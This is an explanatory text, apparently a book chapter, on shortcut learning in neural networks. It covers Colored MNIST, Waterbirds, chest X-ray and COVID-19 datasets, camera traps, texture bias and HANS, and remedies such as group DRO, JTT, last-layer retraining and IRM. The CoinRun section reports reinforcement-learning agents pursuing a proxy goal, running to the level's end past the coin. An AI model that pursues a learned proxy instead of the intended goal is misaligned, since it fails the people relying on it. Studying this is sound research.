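Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST so that colour, the spurious feature, predicts the training labels better than the digit's shape does. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%. A model that recognises every digit correctly can therefore match the labels only about 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green according to its final label, but gave some images the opposite colour: 20% in one part of the training data and 10% in the other. The two rates differ so that a training method can detect that colour's reliability varies. In the test set, 90% of the images have the opposite colour.

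If the two training parts are the same size, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the images. The best possible prediction also takes the digit into account. When digit and colour point to the same label, that label has a probability of 94%. When they conflict, the label indicated by the colour still has a probability of 65%. The digit therefore changes how confident the best prediction is but never changes the answer:

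| Information used | Training accuracy | Cross-entropy loss in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 75% | 0.56 | 75% |
| Colour only | 85% | 0.42 | 10% |
| Both, in the best combination | 85% | 0.35 | 10% |

Over ten runs, ordinary training of a fully connected network gave an average accuracy of 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. Following the colour rule exactly would have given 85% and 10%. The higher training accuracy means the network must have memorised some individual images, and the higher test accuracy means its answers differed from the colour rule on at least 7% of the test images. Otherwise, the network relied on colour, which lowers the training loss. A network that ignored colour would have been less accurate on new images with the same colour correlation as in training.

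In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, people overlooked many features that predicted the category better than shape did. A person who overlooked color in the same way would score lower on Colored MNIST's training set and higher on its test set.

### Why results do not carry over

A change that improves performance on one of these datasets can have no effect on another, or even reduce it, though researchers sometimes treat the datasets as interchangeable tests of the same weakness.

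More training data would not help with the stars and moons. In Waterbirds, more data add more exceptions to the correlation, which favour the core feature, but in Colored MNIST they only strengthen the evidence that colour predicts the label better than digit shape does.

Lowering the training loss also has different effects across these datasets. In Waterbirds, the network eventually has to classify the exceptions correctly to lower the loss further, and worst-group accuracy was highest after the longest training. In Colored MNIST, a network that ignores colour cannot reach the lowest loss. In the stars and moons, either rule can bring the loss close to zero, and changing the architecture was enough to remove the position shortcut. Changing the architecture would help in Colored MNIST only if the new one could not process colour.

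Waterbirds and Colored MNIST both contain exceptions to the planted correlation, and giving those examples extra weight can help because it makes the spurious feature less predictive. This isn't possible with the star-and-moon data, which have no exceptions.

Even two versions of Colored MNIST can differ in this way. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) introduces three variants that link colour to the label by different mechanisms. In one, the researchers colour the digits at random and then select images so that colour and label tend to agree, without flipping any labels. The digit determines the label, as the bird does in Waterbirds, so the most accurate rule no longer uses colour. The images look the same, but a result that depends on the 25% label noise may not hold for this variant.

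### CoinRun: a shortcut in an agent's behaviour

The same design works in reinforcement learning, where a network controls an agent and is trained to increase the agent's reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In the 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin was always at the right end, so going right earned the same reward as reaching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

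Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured this in *CoinRun* on 50,000 new levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. Like the 51.0% in the star-and-moon test, this score means little without knowing what a pure shortcut would achieve. A policy that moved or jumped to the right at random, without looking at the screen, got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because the coin often lies on the way. With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, but the trained agent was also better at surviving, which could explain it.

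Langosco and colleagues then tested which shortcut the agent had learned. In training, the coin stood next to a wall, so going to the wall would have worked as well as going right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent continued through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Another part of the network, the critic, estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin had no clear effect on them. The critic had therefore learned a different shortcut from the part of the network that chooses actions, although both were trained on the same levels.

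The researchers also tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. They trained it to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, it went to the yellow gem 89% of the time. This matches the preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues found in classifiers.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent miss it much less often. In Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was still only 60% when 5% of the training images were exceptions to the correlation. The absolute number of exceptions probably matters, since 2% of CoinRun's 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, whereas the smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images. An agent also produces new situations each time it plays a level, which makes the exceptions harder to memorise than a fixed set of photographs.

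Training examples that break the correlation need not cover every possible position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the training coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. This result did not carry over to another maze task by Langosco and colleagues, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. They placed the cheese in a region around the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

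### Do toy data exaggerate the problem?

Each of these datasets contains a shortcut that its designers expected a network to take. Colored MNIST has 25% label noise so that colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does, and few real datasets contain a pixel that gives away the class. A dataset on which the network learned the intended rule would also make a less striking paper, so the published examples probably over-represent failures. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks usually involve several interacting features that each only partly predict the label and may be impossible to separate. A network might then combine them and fail less dramatically.

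Malhotra and colleagues concede that they engineered their data, but argue that the way people collected popular datasets also introduced biases, and that networks may be using similar cues there. Their experiments do not show that such cues exist in those datasets. Even an imperfect cue did harm in the experiments, since a pixel in 90% of the training images lowered accuracy on images without it by about 20 percentage points.

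A stronger defence of constructed data is that the cause of a failure is known. When a classifier does worse at a new hospital, the cause could be a shortcut, a different scanner, sicker patients or different labelling habits. In the randomised star-and-moon test, only the positions changed. Designers can also make as many examples that break the correlation as they need. Sagawa and colleagues could balance their Waterbirds test set because they made the images themselves, but they could not create more examples of the rare groups in their other datasets.

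This advantage depends on how well the designer controlled the images. For example, the stars and moons differ in size, and some labels in Waterbirds are wrong. The right answer becomes less certain as the images become more natural.

Datasets with a planted correlation are good evidence that a network can learn a shortcut through ordinary training, and they can show how the outcome changes with the strength of the correlation. They reveal little about how common or severe the problem is elsewhere, because the designer decides how far accuracy can fall. In Colored MNIST, 90% of the test images reverse the usual pairing of colour and label in training, so a network that follows colour alone scores 10%. If the test colours were random, the same network would score 50%.

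## The same failure in real data

Networks trained on real data fail in much the same way as the star-and-moon network, but the cause is harder to prove because real correlations are usually partial and several cues overlap. For example, X-rays from two hospitals may differ in markers, contrast and how patients stand, and nobody has a list of these differences beforehand.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

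*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was the label for 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labeling was also more liberal, counting pneumonia whenever a radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility. The hospital an image came from was therefore a strong clue to its label.

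The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The 0.931 is misleading even for the two familiar hospitals. The same network reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, about the same as networks trained on just one of the hospitals (0.802 and 0.750). The combined score is higher because it includes comparisons between hospitals. The published test results imply that in about 74% of all pairs, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the image without it came from NIH. A rule that knows only the hospital ranks all of these pairs correctly. It ties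 on the 24.5% of pairs that come from a single hospital and gets the remaining 1.5% wrong. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is

0.74 + ½ × 0.245 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, which ignores the image completely.

A network can use the rule only if it can recognise the hospital from the X-ray. The researchers trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The metal markers technicians use to show left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source.

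To test whether the correlation caused the gap, the researchers built five datasets that differed only in each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases. Every dataset had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, familiar hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
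| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two training hospitals had equal disease rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. Unequal rates raised its score at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. All five datasets drew on the same two hospitals, so differences in scanners or image processing cannot explain why the gap appeared only with unequal rates. This is strong evidence that the link between hospital and disease inflated the score at the training hospitals.

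There is less evidence that the shortcut made the network worse in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals for the balanced dataset (0.645 to 0.819) and the 9.9% Mount Sinai dataset (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. In the original comparison, the network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than the networks trained on only one (0.815, against 0.756 and 0.725). Much of its apparent drop came from an inflated internal score.

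The problem can also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the images by hand.

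Other shortcuts could go undetected in a test at a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A network that detects tubes could score well at every hospital that follows this practice, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

### COVID-19 and the source of the image

In early COVID-19 datasets, the source of an image predicted the label almost perfectly, as position did for the stars and moons. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reconstructed the kind of dataset several teams had used. The COVID-19 images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers. The negative images came from the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays. The researchers built a second dataset from two collections in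 the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to differ less from each other.

Networks trained on either dataset were nearly perfect on new images from the same dataset and much worse on the other. DeGrave and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over chance. The Spanish dataset had a spurious clue too, although its images came from one region. Front-to-back X-rays, in which the beam enters through the chest, made up 58.1% of its COVID-19 images but only 4.7% of its negative ones. In the first dataset, they were less common in the COVID-19 collection (26%) than in the NIH collection (40%). A network that learned to use the beam's direction as a clue in one dataset would therefore be misled on the other.

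DeGrave and colleagues tested several other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same drop, so excess capacity did not cause it. The meaning of the label could also have changed, because X-rays published in papers probably show clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

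They then swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's probability fell only slightly, to about 99%, so the network did not rely on the marker alone. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the predicted probability. Both edits changed the output far more than nearly all of 1,000 random patches of the same size did. These experiments show that the network used irrelevant cues, but a few edited images cannot show how much each cue contributed to the overall score.

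Even the external scores may overstate how much the networks learned about the disease. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam at new hospitals, so these cues may have helped on both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. In an article by the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school, DeGrave said clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent".

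More careful data collection can remove particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) built networks that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness, and tested whether that property alone could separate positive from negative X-rays. Sharpness and contrast each did so in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method can rule out only the shortcuts that someone thought to test.

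### Animals at unfamiliar camera sites

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) studied photographs from camera traps, which are triggered by passing animals. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and each site has its own mix of species. If one camera photographs mostly bobcats, the rocks and bushes in its background become a clue for "bobcat".

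The dataset had 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. The researchers trained a network on images from ten sites and tested it on images taken at those sites on other days and on images from nine new sites. They did this once with whole images and once with images cropped to the animal:

| Input | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
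| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so a change in how common each animal was probably does not explain the gap. In a separate experiment with cropped images, training on four times as many images from the same sites raised accuracy at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

However, the background may not be the whole cause. Cropping removed most of it and halved the gap in percentage points, but the error still more than doubled at new sites. The remaining gap could come from the background left in the crops or from differences between sites in camera type, lighting and viewing angle. Pasting the same animals onto different backgrounds would have separated these causes, but Beery and colleagues did not do this.

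Their results for detection, which means finding an animal without naming its species, provide some indirect evidence that the networks relied on a link between site and species. Moving to new sites increased the detection error by about 30%, compared with 115% for naming the species in whole images. Worse photographs alone should have increased the detection error more, whereas a link between site and species would mainly affect naming. The two tasks used different networks and different measures of error, though, so this comparison is only suggestive. Of the three cases, this one has the weakest evidence that a particular shortcut caused the failure. Researchers still use the dataset to test models under geographical shift, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

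### Texture against shape

A misleading cue can also be part of the object itself. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the cue-conflict test that includes the cat with elephant skin. Each of its 1,280 images combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. When ResNet-50 named one of the two objects, it chose the one matching the texture 77.9% of the time, while people chose the one matching the shape 95.9% of the time.

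The same architecture can also learn to prefer shape. The researchers trained another ResNet-50 on photographs redrawn in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the original network.

Shape is less necessary for classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain most objects' outlines, still ranked the correct label in its top five for 70% of the test images. The texture of an elephant's skin is a real property of the animal, unlike a hospital's marker, which is an accident of how people collected the data. Relying on texture is a shortcut only if the network should also recognise objects whose surface is unusual or missing, as in a line drawing.

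Recent studies question the test behind the widely accepted claim that convolutional networks prefer texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) repeat the earlier objection that the texture also covered the background. They add that participants in the original study answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have encouraged them to choose shape.

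Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They smoothed the image to reduce texture, and they cut it into 36 patches and shuffled them to disrupt local shape. The table includes DeiT, a vision transformer, and CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text:

| | Parameters | Accuracy kept, less texture | Accuracy kept, patches shuffled |
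|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 26 million | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 26 million | 87% | 62% |
| DeiT | 87 million | 93% | 73% |
| CLIP | 87 million | 95% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. But smoothing removed less texture than shuffling removed shape. By their own measures, smoothing left about 52% of an image's texture, while shuffling patches left only about 18% of its shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the patches. The results show that networks can work with much less texture, but the results are weaker evidence about which cue matters more.

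Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often disagreed about which texture an original conflict image contained. Their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues therefore made new images that isolate either shape or texture, using classes that people can recognise from that cue. ResNet-50's texture preference fell from 0.77 on the old images to 0.49 on the new ones, which is almost exactly neutral.

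The new test, however, measures how well a network can use each cue when the other is absent, whereas the old test measured which cue it follows when the two disagree. A network could use both cues equally well and still follow texture when they conflict.

Together, the two studies show that "networks prefer texture" is too strong as a general rule. They do not show that older networks use shape as people do, since the basic ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy after the patches were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite images more on texture, than networks trained on everyday photographs.

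### Word overlap in language

Language models can take shortcuts too. In textual inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. A model using this shortcut would wrongly decide that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor."

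Training on MNLI, the standard dataset, encouraged models to learn this rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that supported it and 261 that contradicted it, so it was right in 89% of the cases where it applied. They attribute the imbalance to the way crowd workers wrote the sentences. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 had a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, so a model could keep the rule and handle these with a second shortcut based on words such as "not".

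The researchers then built a test set, HANS, in which word overlap was equally common for both answers. Four models that did well on the ordinary MNLI test set, including BERT, were almost always right when overlap gave the correct answer. When overlap gave the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. As with the stars and moons, the average score over both halves of the test set would have been close to the score from guessing.

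BERT scored 0% on sentences in which the subject and object had been swapped. It probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed, since other work had found that it handled subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. The models also did better on HANS when McCoy and colleagues added similar examples to the training set. This suggests that the failure came more from the MNLI examples than from the models' capacity.

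These scores come from 2019 models that learned the task from a single labelled dataset. They are not a guide to current language models, which learn from much broader text and can often answer such questions without training on MNLI alone. A high HANS score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because HANS has been public for years and the model could have learned from its examples.

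### Scale and broad pretraining

Pretraining does not reliably prevent shortcuts. The main networks in the pneumonia, COVID-19 and wildlife studies were all pretrained on ImageNet, but they still did much worse on images from new sources.

Newer and broader training has helped with everyday photographs. In the shuffled-patch test, CLIP kept nearly the same share of its accuracy as people did. Kim and colleagues tested versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images. Every version showed a preference for shape. On the older cue-conflict images, however, OpenCLIP showed no clear preference for shape, so the result depends partly on the test.

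Model size and broad data do not explain all of the improvement. The two ResNet-50 networks in the table have the same architecture and number of parameters, but modern training raised the share of accuracy kept after shuffling from 28% to 62%. CLIP did only slightly better than DeiT, which is the same size. Burgert and colleagues caution that part of the gain may come from training methods that alter images much as the test does.

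The benefit is less certain for specialised images. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tissue samples, textiles, ground surfaces and other images in which fine patterns matter more than outlines. They split each image into low frequencies, which carry gradual changes such as shading, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Networks trained from scratch relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, although the finer detail was more informative. Removing those low frequencies from both the training and the test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary i.i.d. tests and by up to 40% under artificial fog, which mainly changes low frequencies.

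This failure is broader than a shortcut as defined here, because it lowers accuracy even on data like the training data. The network fits its training images with simple features that generalize poorly to new images from the same source.

Şirin and colleagues also tested large pretrained models, including CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and two models made for tissue images. They froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its features. These models could also rely on low frequencies, even when they had been pretrained on tissue images. Some large models reduced the problem, but they required a lot of computation and could be significantly less accurate than small networks trained from scratch on images without the lowest frequencies.

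*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in cancer detection. The researchers imaged the same prostate tissue with a standard stain and with infrared imaging, which records chemical information in ten channels. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the infrared images detected tumours with 76.4% accuracy and an AUC of 0.830, compared with 83.9% and 0.908 for one trained on the stained images.

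The infrared images contained the necessary information. When another network converted them into artificial stained images, a classifier trained on the results reached 83.2%. But the infrared classifier made almost no use of spatial structure. Replacing each image with its average colour in the ten channels, and retraining, changed its test accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The same change lowered the stained-image classifier's accuracy by more than 20 points. The average spectrum is a real sign of disease, so the infrared network failed by making so little use of the shape and arrangement of the tissue, much as the networks of Shah and colleagues failed to use the photographs beside the digits.

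Scale and broad pretraining seem to have reduced the failure on everyday photographs, but it persists in a different form in specialised images. These measurements do not directly test a large model on a correlation as strong as the one in the early COVID-19 data. There is little reason to expect size alone to solve that case, because a pretrained model could fit perfectly correlated training data equally well using either the lungs or the left-right marker.

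## Changes to data and training that prevent the failure

A feature that is easy to learn predicts the label in the training data, and gradient descent learns it first. Minimizing the average loss then does little to make the network learn other features, and the last layer gives the easy feature most of the weight. Researchers have tried to remove each of these causes of the failure, and their results help show which ones matter.

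Researchers usually compare remedies by worst-group accuracy. They divide the test images into groups by label and spurious feature, measure the accuracy in each group and report the lowest. A classifier that used only position would have a worst-group accuracy of 0% on the stars and moons, although its average over four equal groups would be 50%. The measure depends on someone identifying the right groups, and it tends to underestimate the true value when groups are small. If a network's true accuracy were 90% in all four groups and each had 100 test images, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 87% on average.

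### Breaking the correlation in the data

The most direct way to fix the star-and-moon network is to train it on shapes placed anywhere on the canvas. A rule based on position then classifies only half of the training images correctly, so it cannot reduce the loss.

An experimenter who has only the original 4,000 images can shift each one by a random distance each time it appears in training, wrapping pixels that leave one side around to the other. The shifts must be large. If the shapes are 40 pixels wide and high, each centre is at least 20 pixels from the edge of its quarter, so shifts of up to 20 pixels would keep it in that quarter. Drawing the horizontal and vertical shifts uniformly from the full width and height of the canvas would remove the correlation completely.

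Both changes require the experimenter to know that position is the shortcut and that the task doesn't depend on position. Random shifts would make a network less accurate if it has to name the middle digit of a house number. They also leave other shortcuts in place, such as counting white pixels.

A change to the data can also create a new correlation. If the experimenter shifted only the stars, every shape cut in two by the edge of the canvas would be a star. Selecting a subset can also create one by chance, as it did twice in the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. In a sample of tissue images, a black bar covered part of a few pictures, all of healthy tissue. In a sample of faces, background colour apparently became linked to hair colour. The researchers had chosen these samples to strengthen a different correlation, but anyone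 who discards images to balance a dataset takes the same risk.

Generative models can randomise features that are otherwise hard to change, such as the background of a photograph. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) used one model to find the bird in each Waterbirds photograph, another to trace its outline, and a third to repaint everything outside the outline. They made four new versions of each training image, using text prompts such as "lake" or "forest" to set the new background. They then trained a network to represent versions of the same bird similarly, whatever the background, before training it to classify.

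Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 70.8% with ordinary training to 92.5%. Without the step that matched versions of the same bird, it was 89.6%, so the new backgrounds did not account for the whole gain. The final stage also used group DRO, described next, so it is hard to tell how much the repainting contributed. Retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network, which takes far less computation, reached 92.3% in the same comparison. The repainting had a clearer advantage on MetaShift, another dataset with misleading backgrounds, where it scored 81.7% against 72.8%.

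### Minimising the worst group's loss

A small group such as the waterbirds on land has little effect on the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, removes this advantage of large groups by minimising the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over w: max over g of L_g(w)

Here L_g(w) is the average loss on group g. Always training on the worst group alone would be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group an adjustable share q_g of the influence. Each step of their algorithm does the following:

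1. Measure the loss on examples from a group.
2. Multiply that group's q_g by e^(η_q × loss), where η_q is a small step size, and rescale all the shares so that they add up to one.
3. Update the weights by gradient descent, multiplying the group's gradient by q_g.

Suppose η_q is 0.01, one group has a loss of 2.0, and another has a loss of 0.1. After 100 updates of each group's share, the first group's share has grown by a factor of e^1.9, or about 6.7, relative to the second's.

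The method needs a group label for every training image, and it also needs something to stop the network from memorising the exceptions. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for Waterbirds and for the blond-hair task:

| | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | Blond hair, ordinary | Blond hair, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained until it fits every image | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
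| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so the new objective has nothing left to correct. Preventing memorisation without changing the objective made results worse, because the network then stopped fitting the exceptions. Only doing both worked well on both tasks, which supports the view that large networks follow the shortcut and memorise the examples where it fails.

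Accuracy also drops more between training and test for small groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the experimenter chooses. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Under strong weight decay, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

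Giving every group equal influence throughout training is simpler than group DRO, but it doesn't adjust for some groups being harder to fit than others. After careful tuning, it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, against 91.4% for group DRO. On a sentence-pair task in which negation words were the spurious feature, it did worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO scored 77.7%.

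### Training twice

Labelling every training image by group is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a network's early mistakes to find the images that don't fit the spurious correlation. The method trains a first network for a limited number of epochs and collects the training images that network misclassifies. It then trains a second network on the whole training set, with each of those images repeated many times.

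If networks learn the shortcut before the exceptions, the first network's mistakes should consist largely of exceptions. On Waterbirds, it misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of all its mistakes, about 16 times their share of the training set. When Liu and colleagues replaced each mistake with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. The benefit therefore came from the mix of groups and hardly depended on which images in each group the first network had misclassified.

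The second network reached 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO. However, Liu and colleagues used validation images with group labels to choose the length of the first training run and the number of repeats. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, the result fell to 62.5%, worse than ordinary training. The method therefore reduces the need for group labels but doesn't remove it. About 120 labelled validation images were enough on Waterbirds, though performance dropped with half as many.

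Fazla and Hashemi train a first network to rely on the spurious feature, freeze it, and add the logarithms of its probabilities to a second network's outputs during training. Suppose the first network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the majority group and 0.01 on the exceptions. The second network then starts with a margin of about 4.6 on the majority and −4.6 on the exceptions. If 5% of the images are exceptions, they supply about five times as much gradient as all the others together. Because the majority images now contribute little, gradient starvation now hinders learning the shortcut.

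Fazla and Hashemi use the two networks to score how hard each image's spurious and core features are, then use those scores to select a training set. Ordinary training on a tenth of Waterbirds selected this way improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%, without group labels for the training images.

### Retraining only the last layer

The previous methods change how the whole network learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained only the last layer of an ordinary network. That layer multiplies each of the network's internal features by a weight and adds up the results. If the network has learned features for both the bird and the background, new weights in that layer might be enough to stop it from relying on the background.

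Deep feature reweighting starts with ordinary training on the full dataset. It then discards the last layer and freezes the rest of the network. Next, it trains a new last layer on an equal number of images from each group, drawn from a separate dataset with group labels, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. It repeats this with ten random balanced subsets and averages the weights.

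On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly higher than with group DRO. On the blond-hair task, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted as in the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the new layer relied less on the background, which is usually a helpful cue.

So the network had often learned the core feature without using it enough. Kirichenko and colleagues found further support for this when they trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. These networks had all been trained on ImageNet first, though, so much of their ability to recognize birds may have come from there.

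The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture below. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone. When the digit agreed with the label in every image, this still worked if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. So a network can still learn a usable core feature despite gradient starvation, which does the most damage when the correlation has no exceptions and the core feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut.

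Some information is lost before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks by training a new classifier on selected features from every layer. Retraining only the last layer also has a limited effect on a network's reliance on texture. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on photographs with randomised textures, the proportion of cue-conflict images it classified by shape rose only from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81% when the whole network was trained on such photographs.

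### Comparing environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or countries, in which the spurious correlation varies in strength. It does not need labels for the spurious feature. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives the example of cows that stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Grass is a more reliable clue in the second country, while the shape of a cow should be equally informative in both.

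The full objective looks for internal features on which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every environment. That is hard to compute, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss R_e of each environment e:

minimise over f: Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (d/dw R_e(w·f) at w = 1)² ]

Here f is the network's output and w is a single number that multiplies it. The derivative is zero if making all the outputs slightly more or less confident would not lower the loss in that environment. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

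In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one environment and 90% in the other. A network that follows colour with 85% confidence is too confident in the first and not confident enough in the second. The derivatives of its loss with respect to a multiplier on its logits, taken at 1, are +0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. A rule based on the digit is right 75% of the time in both environments, so with 75% confidence it has no penalty. Its cross-entropy loss, summed over the two environments, is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the colour rule. When the penalty is multiplied by a weight λ and added to the loss, the digit rule therefore has the lower total once λ exceeds about 19.

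The penalty is weaker than the idea behind it, because it checks only one number per environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* examines the practical version on a task with just two inputs, the digit's class and its colour. In one of its examples, the digit is wrong about the label in 10% of cases, and colour is wrong in 20% of cases in one environment and 25% in the other. With labels of +1 and −1 and squared error, we can work out what may go wrong. Consider a rule that follows the digit with an output of size 0.96 when the colour agrees with it and 0.29 when it does not. This rule uses colour, yet its penalty is zero in both environments:

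| Rule | Average training error | Error when colour is wrong in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Digit only (output always 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Rule with outputs 0.96 and 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Best rule without the penalty | 0.31 | 0.61 |

Training with a large λ would select the second rule over the first and do worse than ordinary training after the shift. In this small example, all three rules still give the same answers as the digit, so only their confidence gets worse.

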